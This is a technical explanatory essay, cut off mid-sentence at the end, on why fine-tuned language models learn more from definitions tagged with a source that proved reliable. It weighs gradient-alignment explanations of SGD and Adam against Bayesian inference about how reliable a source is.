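# Why language models learn more from sources that look reliable: gradient alignment or inference about the source

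## What the experiments found and what needs explaining

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of what it knows about the world comes from training text of very mixed quality, and the prediction task gives false sentences as much weight as true ones. Even so, after training on text in which one source proves right and another proves wrong, a model can learn more from new statements by the first source, although nothing in the later training rewards the difference. This finding is called implicit meta-learning. Some researchers look for the cause in the mechanics of training, others in something the model has inferred about its sources.

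Suppose a Wikipedia article says "bgn means Charles Darwin", and a post on the anonymous forum 4chan says "qwe means Marie Curie". A reader who has learned to trust Wikipedia more than 4chan will believe that bgn means Darwin but stay undecided about qwe. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov used this example in a July 2024 thread introducing *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The paper's experiments, which use artificial sources instead of the two websites, suggest that a language model behaves like this reader. It is more likely to answer later questions as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie.

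Here, a model internalises a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. A model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will direct a traveller who asks how to get to the tower to Rome. A model that has only memorised the sentence could repeat it word for word and still direct the traveller to Paris.

### The two-stage experiment

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text, and the gradient of the loss describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a batch, a small random portion of the training data, changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a narrower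 set of texts after the model's main training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, using batches of 256 short texts and Adafactor, an SGD-based optimiser. From a database of notable people, they took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings that each stood for the same person throughout. For example, Cleopatra might become xyz, and the model would train on the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". They also made the dates less precise, giving only the century for dates before 1900 and only the decade for twentieth-century dates, because a birth date of 20 July 356 BC would have let the model identify Alexander the Great without a definition.

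A definition in this experiment is a line containing a source tag, an alias and a person's name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag represents the source. It is a random string of six characters, chosen to keep the model from relying on what it already knew about a word such as "define". The two most important tags are equivalent at the start. The researchers repeated the main experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people each time, so any consistent difference in how the model treats the two tags must come from the fine-tuning.

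The first stage of training establishes which tag is reliable. The model goes through a shuffled mix of definitions and question-answer pairs 20 times, with each definition and each pair as a separate text. When a definition has the reliable tag, the answers are consistent with it. For example, xyz is defined as Cleopatra, and the answers include that xyz was a queen. When a definition has the unreliable tag, the answers contradict it. For example, abc is defined as Socrates, but the answers about abc are false of Socrates, such as that abc lived in the United Kingdom. Only definitions with the reliable tag therefore help the model predict the answers. Because a definition never appears in the same text as the related questions, the model can connect them only through its parameters.

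The second stage introduces the alias bgn. Neither bgn nor Darwin appeared in the first stage. One new definition begins with the reliable tag and links bgn to Darwin, while another begins with the unreliable tag and links qwe to Curie. The model goes through all the new definitions ten times, with no questions in this stage. After training, the researchers ask the six questions about bgn, including what bgn did and when bgn was born, and then ask the same questions about qwe.

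The replies are scored by exact match, the fraction of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the accepted answers. In the second stage, the accepted answers are always those true of the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition carries. An answer that fits Curie therefore counts as correct for qwe, even though the tag's record gives a reason to doubt the definition. The score measures how far the model has accepted a definition as true, so a model that had learned to distrust the unreliable tag completely would score badly.

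The division of the 4,000 people looks like this, with the published proportions turned into head counts:

| Group | People | What the model trains on | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag, answers agree | 1,000 | Definitions and questions, first stage | Gives the reliable tag its record |
| Unreliable tag, answers contradict | 1,000 | Definitions and questions, first stage | Gives the unreliable tag its record |
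| Alias without a definition | 400 | Questions only, first stage | Baseline |
| Real name kept | 400 | Questions only, first stage | Baseline |
| Reliable tag, new aliases | 320 | Definitions only, second stage | Main comparison |
| Unreliable tag, new aliases | 320 | Definitions only, second stage | Main comparison |
| Unseen tag, new aliases | 320 | Definitions only, second stage | Baseline |
| New alias without a definition | 240 | Nothing | Floor for guessing |

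### What the model did with each source

For people in the first stage, the researchers trained the model on five of the six questions and held back one as a test. Aliases with a reliable definition did better on the held-back question than aliases with no definition. This is expected, because a model that connects xyz with Cleopatra will also predict the training answers about xyz better. Aliases with a contradicted definition did slightly worse than aliases with none, so the model had absorbed even the misleading definitions to some extent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to simple association between an alias and the name next to it. The baseline with real names did only moderately better than the aliases without definitions, so five answers about an unknown person already help a good deal with the sixth.

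The main result came from the second stage, where exact match was higher for new aliases with the reliable tag than for new aliases with the unreliable one. The researchers call such differences small but significant. Guessing alone would put both groups above zero, because questions about gender or occupation have few likely answers. A model that has never seen an alias will still sometimes guess correctly that its owner was male.

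Entity attribution questions test the effect more directly by asking the model whom an alias stands for. The researchers used four wordings, among them "What is the name of xyz?", none of which had appeared in training. Scores were lower overall than on the ordinary questions, but the gap between the two tags was wider. The effect is therefore not limited to the question format that the model had practised. On the same test, however, new definitions with an unseen tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which a simple explanation based on earned trust does not predict.

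These direct questions also gave an odd result about the first stage. The answers about abc were true of a real person other than Socrates, but the model never named that person when asked who abc was. It had learned facts about abc without identifying the person they described, though the blurred dates may have made that nearly impossible.

A second dataset covered about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, with four questions about each. Across 30 runs, the effect appeared again on every type of question. On the ordinary questions it was smaller than in the dataset about people, which the researchers attribute to the harder material.

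The effect also does not depend on separating the stages. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all the data into a single round of fine-tuning, the difference between the tags was just as strong. They still prefer the two-stage version as evidence, with good reason. In a single round, the model learns each tag's record while it learns the new definitions, and the two processes could interact in ways that are hard to trace. With two stages, everything the model has learned about the tags' records is in its parameters before it is trained on bgn.

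### Definitions in the prompt, and the names of the effect

One control shows how unusual the main result is. The researchers put each alias's definition directly before its questions in the prompt, in both training and testing. They fine-tuned the model on only the first-stage people, then tested it on new aliases. It relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable one. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt as it answers. The model was not trained on the new aliases, so this result does not involve a change in how it learns from them.

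The control is also the easy case, because a model with the tag in view can apply what it has learned about the tag. In the main experiment, a question about bgn contains no tag, and the definition that did contain one can affect the answer only through the changes it made to the parameters.

The effect's first name came from this contrast. *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023), a workshop paper, presented it as the counterpart of in-context learning. A second workshop version, *Meta- (out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), followed later that year. The group used "out-of-context learning" to mean a model's use, at test time, of the meaning of texts from its training, and added "meta" for the change in learning that shows up in the second stage. Many readers found these terms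 confusing. Krasheninnikov recalls that NeurIPS, a major conference, rejected the paper although every reviewer had voted to accept it, and that the group then switched to "implicit meta-learning", the name used in the version published at the ICML conference in July 2024. Parts of the field still use the older wording, but all three names refer to the same effect.

"Meta-learning" means learning how to learn. The best-known meta-learning method is MAML, which Finn and colleagues published in 2017. It is designed to find starting parameters from which a few further training steps will generalise well. In the tag experiment, the first stage leaves the model at a starting point with a similar property. If the second stage had included questions like those in the first, learning more from the reliable definitions would have been the right way to generalise. The meta-learning is "implicit" because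 ordinary next-word prediction led to this starting point, although no one designed the training to find it.

### Which models show the effect

The effect grows with model size in the Pythia family and first becomes noticeable at one billion parameters. It also appears in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. On the harder data about creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model shows it.

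The effect may grow with model size partly because larger models know more facts. A model that does not know that Socrates never lived in the United Kingdom cannot notice that the answers about abc contradict the definition, so for that model the two tags have much the same record. The trend would then be weaker evidence that larger models learn more readily whom to trust. Knowledge from pre-training is not strictly necessary for the effect, since the researchers also found it in a small transformer trained from scratch and in an image classifier.

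The weakest results come from T5-3B. Unlike Pythia, it has separate parts for reading an input and writing an output, and only the output counts towards the loss. The researchers used the tag and the alias as the input and the name as the output. In the main text they cite T5 as evidence that the effect is not confined to models like Pythia, but they are more guarded in the appendix. With a single round of fine-tuning, something like the effect seems to appear, but accuracy falls as training goes on, and they write that it is unclear what is happening. With two stages and the data about people, the first-stage difference between the tags is barely visible, though the researchers describe "ICL" as clearly present in the caption, presumably a slip for IML (implicit meta-learning). With two stages and the data about creative works, neither effect seems to occur. T5 therefore adds little evidence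 that the effect extends beyond one architecture, and the image classifier is better evidence.

### The puzzle

In the second stage the model minimises a loss of the form

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(\text{tag}_i,\ \text{alias}_i,\ \text{name}_i),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, the sum runs over the new definitions, and p is the probability that the model gives to the text of each one. Questions do not enter into it. A model could bring this loss down by learning the definitions as bare strings of characters, without ever answering a question about bgn differently. It could also bring it down while coming to believe every definition, or only those with the unreliable tag. The formula has no term that would favour one of these outcomes over another.

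The model learns to predict both sets of definitions about equally well, and the difference between them appears when it is asked questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that the training losses for all definitions are essentially identical within each stage, so the model can predict the line about qwe about as well as the line about bgn. An average over whole definitions could hide a small difference confined to the names, but the similar losses make it unlikely that the model failed to take in the unreliable definitions.

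One definition changes the model's answers more than another, even though both have the same form, get the same number of training steps and end at nearly the same loss. The difference between them is a random string whose significance the model learned earlier, from examples about other people.

A natural interpretation is that the tags acquire meanings during the first stage. The reliable tag comes to mean something like "is" and the unreliable one something like "isn't", so the second stage in effect teaches the model that bgn is Darwin and that qwe isn't Curie. The researchers find this interpretation interesting but don't consider it an explanation, partly because it would not have led them to predict the result. Krasheninnikov puts the objection more sharply, saying that it doesn't explain why the model would change how it updates based on these meanings when it could merely use them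 in context.

The objection is a good one. A person told that qwe isn't Curie will recall the sentence when qwe comes up and take account of the "isn't". It is far from obvious that a model does anything similar. Gradient steps on "qwe isn't Curie" and "bgn is Darwin" each make their own string more probable. For the meaning of the tag to matter later, either the two steps must store something different in the parameters, or they store much the same thing and the model uses it differently when it answers. The "is" and "isn't" reading is compatible with both possibilities but doesn't describe either mechanism.

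Krasheninnikov and colleagues have offered two explanations since the first workshop paper. One starts from SGD, which, with small batches, tends to favour parameters at which a step on one text also helps with others. The first stage of training may have brought the model to a point where this holds more for reliable definitions and their associated questions than for unreliable ones. A step on the line about bgn would then also improve the answers about bgn. The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model learns in the first stage to answer using the reliable definitions it has stored and not the unreliable ones, and then treats new definitions the same way.

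The researchers regard the two explanations as compatible, since the first concerns why training would produce the effect and the second concerns what form it takes in the parameters. They found some evidence for the first, but they list the lack of a conclusive explanation as the chief limitation of their work. In 2024, Krasheninnikov said, "We're still not sure." A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), describes the effect as inference, in which the model forms a hypothesis about a source's reliability from what the source stated and what turned out to be true. The paper does not explain how a gradient step would come to depend on this inference.

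These results from 2023 and 2024 are preliminary, and the setting is rather artificial. The sources are random strings, the statements are three-part lines, and the language models trained on the same texts ten or twenty times, which is unusual. The largest model had seven billion parameters. Still, the experiments show that ordinary training can change how much a model later learns from a given source, and the setting is simple enough to test rival explanations against each other.

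## The case for gradient alignment

The SGD-based explanation depends on gradient alignment, the degree to which the gradients of two texts point in the same direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suppose that the first stage of training aligns the gradients of definitions and their questions more when the definitions are reliable, and that this difference carries over to new definitions. The tag would then have an update-time effect, changing what a training step writes into the parameters rather than what the model uses when it answers.

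### From aligned gradients to better answers

Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A step of size η on the definition moves the parameters by $-\eta g_d$, which changes the loss on the question by about

$$-\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q .$$

The inner product $g_d \cdot g_q$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The step on the definition improves the answer when the inner product is positive, leaves it unchanged when it is zero, and makes it worse when it is negative. If the first stage has left the inner product larger for definitions with the reliable tag, the model will learn more about bgn than about qwe from lines of the same form.

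The formula is accurate for one small step. The second stage takes about 40 steps, and the gradients change along the way. But the effects of many small steps add up to nearly the whole change in the question's loss, so any run on definitions that improves the answers must pass through points where the two gradients are aligned. This part of the hypothesis is therefore hard to deny, but it is also hard to use as evidence, because a model that had inferred which source to trust would show aligned gradients too. The hypothesis is distinguished by its claim about where the alignment comes from.

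### Two steps in a row

The central calculation comes from research on meta-learning at OpenAI, by Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Take two batches with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$. At the starting parameters $\theta_0$ their gradients are $g_1$ and $g_2$, and their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, are $H_1$ and $H_2$. A Hessian describes how a gradient changes as the parameters move. After a step on the first batch, the parameters are at $\theta_0 - \eta g_1$, where the gradient of the second batch is no longer $g_2$ but roughly $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$. The second step therefore ends at

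$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \eta (g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1 .$$

With the batches in the opposite order, the last term would be $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. The derivative of $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is $H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2$, so the average over the two orders is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_2] \approx \theta_0 - \eta (g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

A single step on both batches would produce only the $g_1 + g_2$ part. The remaining part moves the parameters in the direction that increases the inner product of the two gradients. This part appears in neither loss and arises because SGD computes the second gradient after the first step has changed the parameters.

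Nichol and colleagues found the same term in algorithms that people had designed for learning to learn. MAML finds its starting parameters by differentiating through the training steps on each task. FOMAML is a cheaper version that ignores the second derivatives. Reptile, which the OpenAI group introduced, is simpler still: it picks a task, takes k ordinary steps on it, and moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. To leading order, all three updates combine the gradient of the average loss with half the gradient of the inner product between two batches of the same task, in these proportions:

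| Algorithm | Weight on lowering the average loss | Weight on raising the inner product |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | 2(k − 1)η |
| FOMAML | 1 | (k − 1)η |
| Reptile | k | ½k(k − 1)η |

For a given number of steps k and step size η, MAML gives the inner product four times as much weight as Reptile does, relative to the average loss. In every case this relative weight grows with k and η, though the expansion holds only while kη is small. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) restates the result and explains that the weights differ because FOMAML uses the gradient at the end of the run on a task, while Reptile adds up the gradients along the whole path.

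Reptile's steps within a task are ordinary SGD, but that alone does not show that ordinary fine-tuning is a weak form of meta-learning. Reptile takes all k steps on one task before it turns to the next, whereas fine-tuning on shuffled definitions and questions mixes the tasks. Nichol and colleagues discuss a case in which this difference would matter a great deal. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the model has to predict the whole wave from a few points. They argue that joint training on all the waves should be useless because waves with random phases average out to zero. Reptile found a starting point from which a small network could fit a new wave from ten points in 32 steps. They compared Reptile with MAML and an untrained network but did not report results for a jointly trained one, so the claim about joint training rests on the argument alone. If that claim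 is right, small steps on a mixed stream of data do not in general produce a model that learns quickly, even though the inner-product term is present there too.

Mixed batches extend the term to pairs of texts from different tasks. *Sequential Reptile* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used this to fine-tune multilingual models. It drew each batch from a randomly chosen language, took a series of steps, and then moved the starting parameters towards the end point. On question answering in nine languages, it reached an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) of 78.5, compared with 76.5 for ordinary joint fine-tuning and 77.5 for Reptile with separate languages.

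They wanted a special method because the cosine similarity between the gradients of different languages tended to fall during ordinary joint fine-tuning. This complicates the gradient alignment account, since any pull towards alignment did not prevent the fall. The hypothesis about tags could still hold, because it needs only a difference in alignment between reliable and unreliable definitions, but we cannot assume that fine-tuning makes gradients more alike.

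### The loss that SGD follows on average

Krasheninnikov and colleagues rest their hypothesis mainly on a related result by Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. It covers a full pass through the training data in m batches and compares SGD with gradient flow, the smooth path that training would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the end point of SGD after one pass lies close to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss,

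$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert g_k \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_k$ is now the gradient on batch k. The extra term penalises large batch gradients. With $g$ for the mean of the batch gradients, it splits into two penalties:

$$\tilde{L} = L + \frac{\eta}{4} \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert g_k - g \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty on $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is there even if every step uses the whole dataset. The other penalty is on the variance of the gradients across batches, and it exists only because SGD splits the data. This is the part that matters for gradient alignment. For two batches the variance is

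$$V = \tfrac14 \lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2 = \tfrac14 \left( \lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_2 \rVert^2 - 2\, g_1 \cdot g_2 \right),$$

so it falls when the gradients turn towards each other, but also when both of them simply shrink. Lower variance implies better alignment only if the lengths of the gradients stay about the same, a condition that Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

Experimental evidence supports the modified loss. Smith and colleagues trained networks at a small learning rate, where the penalty is naturally weak, and found that adding the penalty to the loss by hand improved test accuracy. The penalty therefore plausibly accounts for part of the benefit of larger learning rates. However, such experiments test networks on the same kind of examples they were trained on, and nothing in those examples serves as a source tag.

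The derivation describes only the average over shuffles, not the variation between individual runs. It also assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches in a pass is small, which Smith and colleagues themselves call "an extreme approximation". The first stage of the tag experiment has about 63 batches per pass, covering 2,000 definitions and 14,000 questions.

If a model can fit every training text perfectly, all the batch gradients are zero at each perfect solution, so the original and modified losses have the same global minima. The penalty then does not distinguish between perfect solutions and can only affect the path training takes to reach one. A large model that goes through the same short texts 20 times may come fairly close to this situation. The difference between the tags would have to arise along that path and persist, which is possible, but the modified loss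 does not guarantee it.

### How the comparison changes the result

The two calculations seem to disagree. In the first, SGD increases the inner product of the gradients. In the second, it penalises their lengths, and the penalty has no separate reward for agreement. Both are correct, because they compare the same steps with different things. A one-dimensional example makes this easy to check. Let

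$$L_1 = \tfrac12 (\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12 (\theta - 3)^2,$$

with a start at θ = 0 and a step size of 0.1. The gradients at the start are −1 and −3. One combined step uses both and reaches 0.40. SGD reaches 0.39 if it takes the batch with $L_1$ first and 0.37 if it takes $L_2$ first, an average of 0.38. Gradient flow on the mean loss for the same total time, 0.2, reaches $2(1 - e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.363.

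| SGD's average of 0.38 compared with | End point | Inner product there | Leading difference made by SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on both batches | 0.40 | 1.56 | $+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$ |
| Two steps on the mean loss | 0.38 | 1.62 | $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla V$ |
| Gradient flow on the mean loss | 0.363 | 1.68 | $-\frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla(\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_2 \rVert^2)$ |

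At 0.38 the inner product is 1.62, higher than after the combined step and lower than after gradient flow. All three values are well below the starting value of 3. SGD has "aligned" the gradients only in the sense that a single combined step would have reduced their inner product further. When SGD is compared with gradient flow, the alignment term cancels, because the flow contains an identical term. The remaining term pushes towards shorter gradients, and here it moves the parameter faster towards 2, the minimum of the mean loss. Gradient flow on the modified loss ends at about 0.379, so the formula of Smith and colleagues explains nearly the whole gap between 0.363 and 0.38.

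The comparison with two steps on the mean loss comes from *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning* (Dandi, Barba and Jaggi, 2021). It keeps the number and size of the steps the same and changes only whether each step uses one batch or all of them, which makes it the fairest test of what small batches contribute. The paper's theorem shows a pull towards lower gradient variance for any number of steps, provided that each sequence of batches is as likely as its reverse. In the example above the pull is zero, because the two losses have the same curvature and so their gradients differ by 2 everywhere.

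The pull appears once the curvatures differ. Suppose the second loss is steeper, $L_2 = (\theta - 3)^2$. SGD then reaches 0.66 on average, while two steps on the mean loss reach 0.6475. The extra movement is toward θ = 5, where the two gradients are equal, although neither loss has its minimum there. The effect that the account needs does exist, but it is small, because it grows with the square of the step size while the ordinary movement grows in proportion to the step size.

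Dandi and colleagues also built an algorithm, GradAlign, that reproduces the pull towards gradient alignment even when each update uses a very large amount of data. It computes each batch's gradient at a slightly shifted point, and the size of the shift sets the strength of the pull. A version for federated learning, in which many separate clients train one model on their own data, generalised better than two established methods. In ordinary SGD the pull always comes with small batches, so GradAlign makes it possible to study the two separately.

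Rosca's (2023) doctoral thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, explains why such different descriptions can coexist. Matching a flow to a set of steps fixes the flow's correction only at the starting parameters, so several flows fit equally well. Rosca let the flow depend on the starting parameters and derived a modified loss for a specific sequence of batches, without averaging over orders. This loss penalises the length of the mean gradient and rewards agreement between each batch's gradient and the gradients of earlier batches at the starting parameters. Longer gradients would also increase the reward, but the penalty discourages them. Proponents of gradient alignment can therefore claim a pull towards agreement in individual runs as well as on average, as long as they don't treat it as the only valid description of SGD.

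### Why reliable definitions would align more

In these calculations, the pull toward aligned gradients applies to every pair of batches, whatever tags they contain, so the account needs a further premise to explain why a model learns more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that aligning gradients is "less harmful" to the training loss when the definitions are consistent with the answers.

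For example, a model that has already learned about Cleopatra could easily align the definition of xyz with the questions about xyz. If learning the definition makes the model treat xyz like Cleopatra, the answer that xyz was a queen becomes more likely, and so do the other correct answers. Treating abc like Socrates makes the false answer that abc lived in the United Kingdom less likely. To align the definition of abc with its false answers, the model would need a special arrangement in which learning the Socrates definition makes the United Kingdom a more likely answer, and another for every other alias with the unreliable tag. Training would therefore align the reliable definitions with their questions and mostly leave the unreliable ones alone.

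Let a tag's link be the amount by which a gradient step on a definition with that tag shifts answers about the alias towards the facts about the named person. For the reliable tag, a stronger link raises the inner product between the gradients for a definition and for its training questions. For the unreliable tag, a stronger link lowers it, because the training answers contradict those facts. A pull towards larger inner products would therefore strengthen the reliable tag's link and weaken the unreliable tag's, so the premise needs no separate claim about harm.

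If the first stage worked mainly by weakening the unreliable tag's link, a tag the model had never seen would keep its original link, which could also explain the unseen tag's surprisingly good scores on entity attribution questions. It is still unclear why the reliable tag scored lower than the unseen one. The unseen tag's scores are harder to explain if the first stage mainly strengthened the reliable tag.

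The gradient account also has to explain how new definitions inherit the link. A new definition has the same tag and form as the old ones, but a different alias and name. The link will carry over to bgn only if it depends on the tag and not on the particular people in the first stage. With a thousand aliases for each tag, a single adjustment tied to the tag might well be easier to learn than a thousand separate ones. But this is an argument about how neural networks generalise, and it doesn't follow from the expansion, which concerns only texts on which the model trains. An adjustment that depends on the tag and controls how far the tagged statements affect later answers is also close to a representation of how trustworthy the source is, so the gradient account begins to overlap with the inference account.

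Another doubt is whether the pull is strong enough. In the first stage, only about one in 13,000 pairs of texts joins a definition to a question about the same alias. Two successive batches of 256 texts form 65,536 pairs, and only about five of them are of this kind. These few pairs push in a consistent direction across thousands of aliases, and the other pairs need not cancel them out. Even so, most of the pull comes from agreement between other texts, such as two questions about occupations.

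Minimising the ordinary loss exerts a more direct pressure, because it already favours parameters that make the model use reliable definitions in its answers. Gradient alignment could be a by-product of this, with no contribution from small batches. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured better alignment for new reliable definitions, and the effect weakened as they increased the batch size, but they consider it unclear whether the implicit bias of SGD is responsible.

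### The trouble with Adafactor

All the calculations so far assume plain SGD, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues mostly used Adafactor. Like the optimiser Adam, Adafactor divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so parameters with small gradients change more than they would under SGD.

Part of the argument survives this change. Suppose that the scaling stays fixed over two steps, and write it as a diagonal matrix P, so that a step on a batch moves the parameters by $-\eta P g$. Repeating the expansion gives an average extra movement of

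$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, P\, \nabla \left( g_1^{\top} P\, g_2 \right).$$

When the optimiser scales each parameter's step, two steps in a row still increase the inner product of the gradients relative to one combined step, but the inner product now gives some parameters more weight than others. The same weighted inner product determines how much a scaled step on one text helps with another, so the account can keep its central claim for a short stretch of training. Over longer stretches, the scaling changes in response to past gradients, and the optimiser's memory of those gradients has effects of its own.

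Research on these effects gives the account little help. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, worked out the counterpart of the modified loss for Adam when each step uses all the data. The correction involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, known as its 1-norm, multiplied by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left( \frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2} \right),$$

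where β₁ sets how long Adam remembers past gradients and β₂ how long it remembers their squares. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999, or −1,980. The sign is the opposite of the one for gradient descent, so Adam typically works against a reduction in the size of the gradient. In tests on image classifiers, settings with a stronger predicted effect of this kind generalised worse.

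The sign reverses when the small constant that prevents division by zero in Adam is large compared with the gradients, which can happen late in training. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, which adds a decaying average of earlier steps to each new one. With β₁ = 0, Adam becomes RMSProp, and the bracket is negative for every value of β₂, at least while the constant is small. Adafactor in its usual memory-saving form has no momentum, so it resembles RMSProp, but only partly, because it also compresses its record of past gradients.

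*How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025), a later paper, extends the analysis with a general method for replacing an optimiser that remembers past gradients with one that does not, plus a correction to the loss. The method shows that AdamW, the version of Adam commonly used for language models, has this tendency to work against smaller gradients, while Lion, a newer optimiser, does not. The bias therefore depends on the details of the optimiser and is not a general property of training in steps.

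*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) analyses training with small batches. For SGD with momentum, the correction penalises both the size of the mean gradient and the variance across examples, so the theory behind gradient alignment carries over well. For Adam, the noise from small batches adds five further terms. Two of them can offset Adam's tendency to work against smaller gradients, and they grow as the batch shrinks. The balance depends on how the batch size compares with a noise scale, defined as the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. A larger β₂ strengthens the pressure towards smaller gradients when the batch is well below twice this scale, and weakens it when the batch is well above. Experiments with a small transformer, and with a language model of 280 million parameters trained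 on about 25 billion tokens, showed the predicted reversal.

Smaller gradients are not necessarily aligned, though. The terms in the analysis most similar to SGD's penalty on gradient variance involve changes in the covariance of the per-example gradients. Cattaneo and Shigida use a heuristic argument to treat one of these terms as having no consistent direction, and they neglect the others because their coefficients are small. They were studying the sharpness of the loss, not alignment, so this does not prove that Adam lacks a tendency to favour agreement between gradients. But neither paper establishes that Adam has one or derives a result for Adafactor. The modified loss of Smith and colleagues therefore cannot simply be applied to the language models in the tag experiment. The theoretical case for those models rests on the scaled version of the two-step argument, which holds over short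 stretches of training and compares SGD-like steps with one combined step.

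## The case for inference about the source

The gradient account needs an adjustment that depends on the tag. Latent-source inference treats this adjustment as an estimate of how trustworthy the source is. On this view, the model learns to estimate trustworthiness because doing so helps it predict text, and it gives more weight to statements from sources it rates as more trustworthy.

### A source with unknown reliability

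A generative model, which describes how the data might have come about, makes the idea precise. Each source has a reliability r between 0 and 1, unknown to the reader, and each of its statements is independently true with probability r. The reader learns from questions whether some of the statements are true, and infers r from these cases.

Suppose that every value of r is equally likely at first. If the questions confirm k of a source's n statements, Bayes' rule gives a posterior, the reader's updated distribution over r, that is proportional to $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$. The mean of the posterior is the probability that the source's next statement is true:

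$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid k, n] = \frac{\int_0^1 r^{k+1}(1-r)^{n-k}\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^{k}(1-r)^{n-k}\,dr} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

A source with 20 confirmed statements out of 20 has an expected reliability of 21/22, a source with none confirmed out of 20 has 1/22, and a source with no record has 1/2. A reader should therefore believe a new definition most if it has the reliable tag, less if it has an unseen tag, and least if it has the unreliable tag.

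These beliefs also imply probabilities for answers. Let g be the probability that an answer fitting the named person would be right even if the definition were false. A reader who expects the source to have reliability r gives that answer a probability of $r + (1-r)g$. For a question about the region where someone lived, g might be 0.4, because many people share a region. For a question about who an alias stands for, g is close to zero, because there are thousands of candidates.

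| Tag | Record | Expected reliability | Region, g = 0.4 | Name, g ≈ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 20 of 20 confirmed | 21/22 ≈ 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Unseen | None | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Unreliable | 0 of 20 confirmed | 1/22 ≈ 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags is about 0.55 for regions and 0.91 for names. This agrees with the wider gap that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found on entity attribution questions, but exact match scores the answer, not its probability. A reader who always gave the most probable name would say that qwe is Curie even when the tag is unreliable, because 1/22 is far higher than any other person's probability. The actual record of about 1,000 contradicted definitions lowers Curie's probability to 1/1,002, or 0.1%, which is still about four times the probability of each of the other 3,999 people. An ideal Bayesian reader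 giving its best guess would therefore show no gap on these questions. To predict the gap, the account needs the further assumption that a reader is less likely to answer with a weakly held belief, for instance because recall is imperfect.

A different prior changes the gaps between the three tags' expected reliabilities but not their order. If the reader starts out expecting nine statements in ten to be true, with the confidence that ten earlier cases would justify, the expected reliabilities become 29/30 for the reliable tag, 9/10 for the unseen tag and 9/30 for the unreliable tag. The unseen tag is then close to the reliable one, but no prior can put it ahead, because a perfect record never lowers the expected reliability. The unseen tag's high scores on entity attribution questions are therefore a problem for this model.

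### Inference within a single text

The idea that language models infer hidden facts about a text's source predates the tag experiment. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the likely author of the text so far. The model's representations of these are only partial and approximate, but they influence what it writes next.

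Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which every article has one author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. The articles do not identify their authors. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, which reads text one token (a word or other small piece of text) at a time, on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it generated text that fitted this type 89% of the time.

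Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already given a similar idea a mathematical form. They suppose that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that affects all its sentences. A model that predicts such documents well also has to take the possible concepts into account when it reads a prompt:

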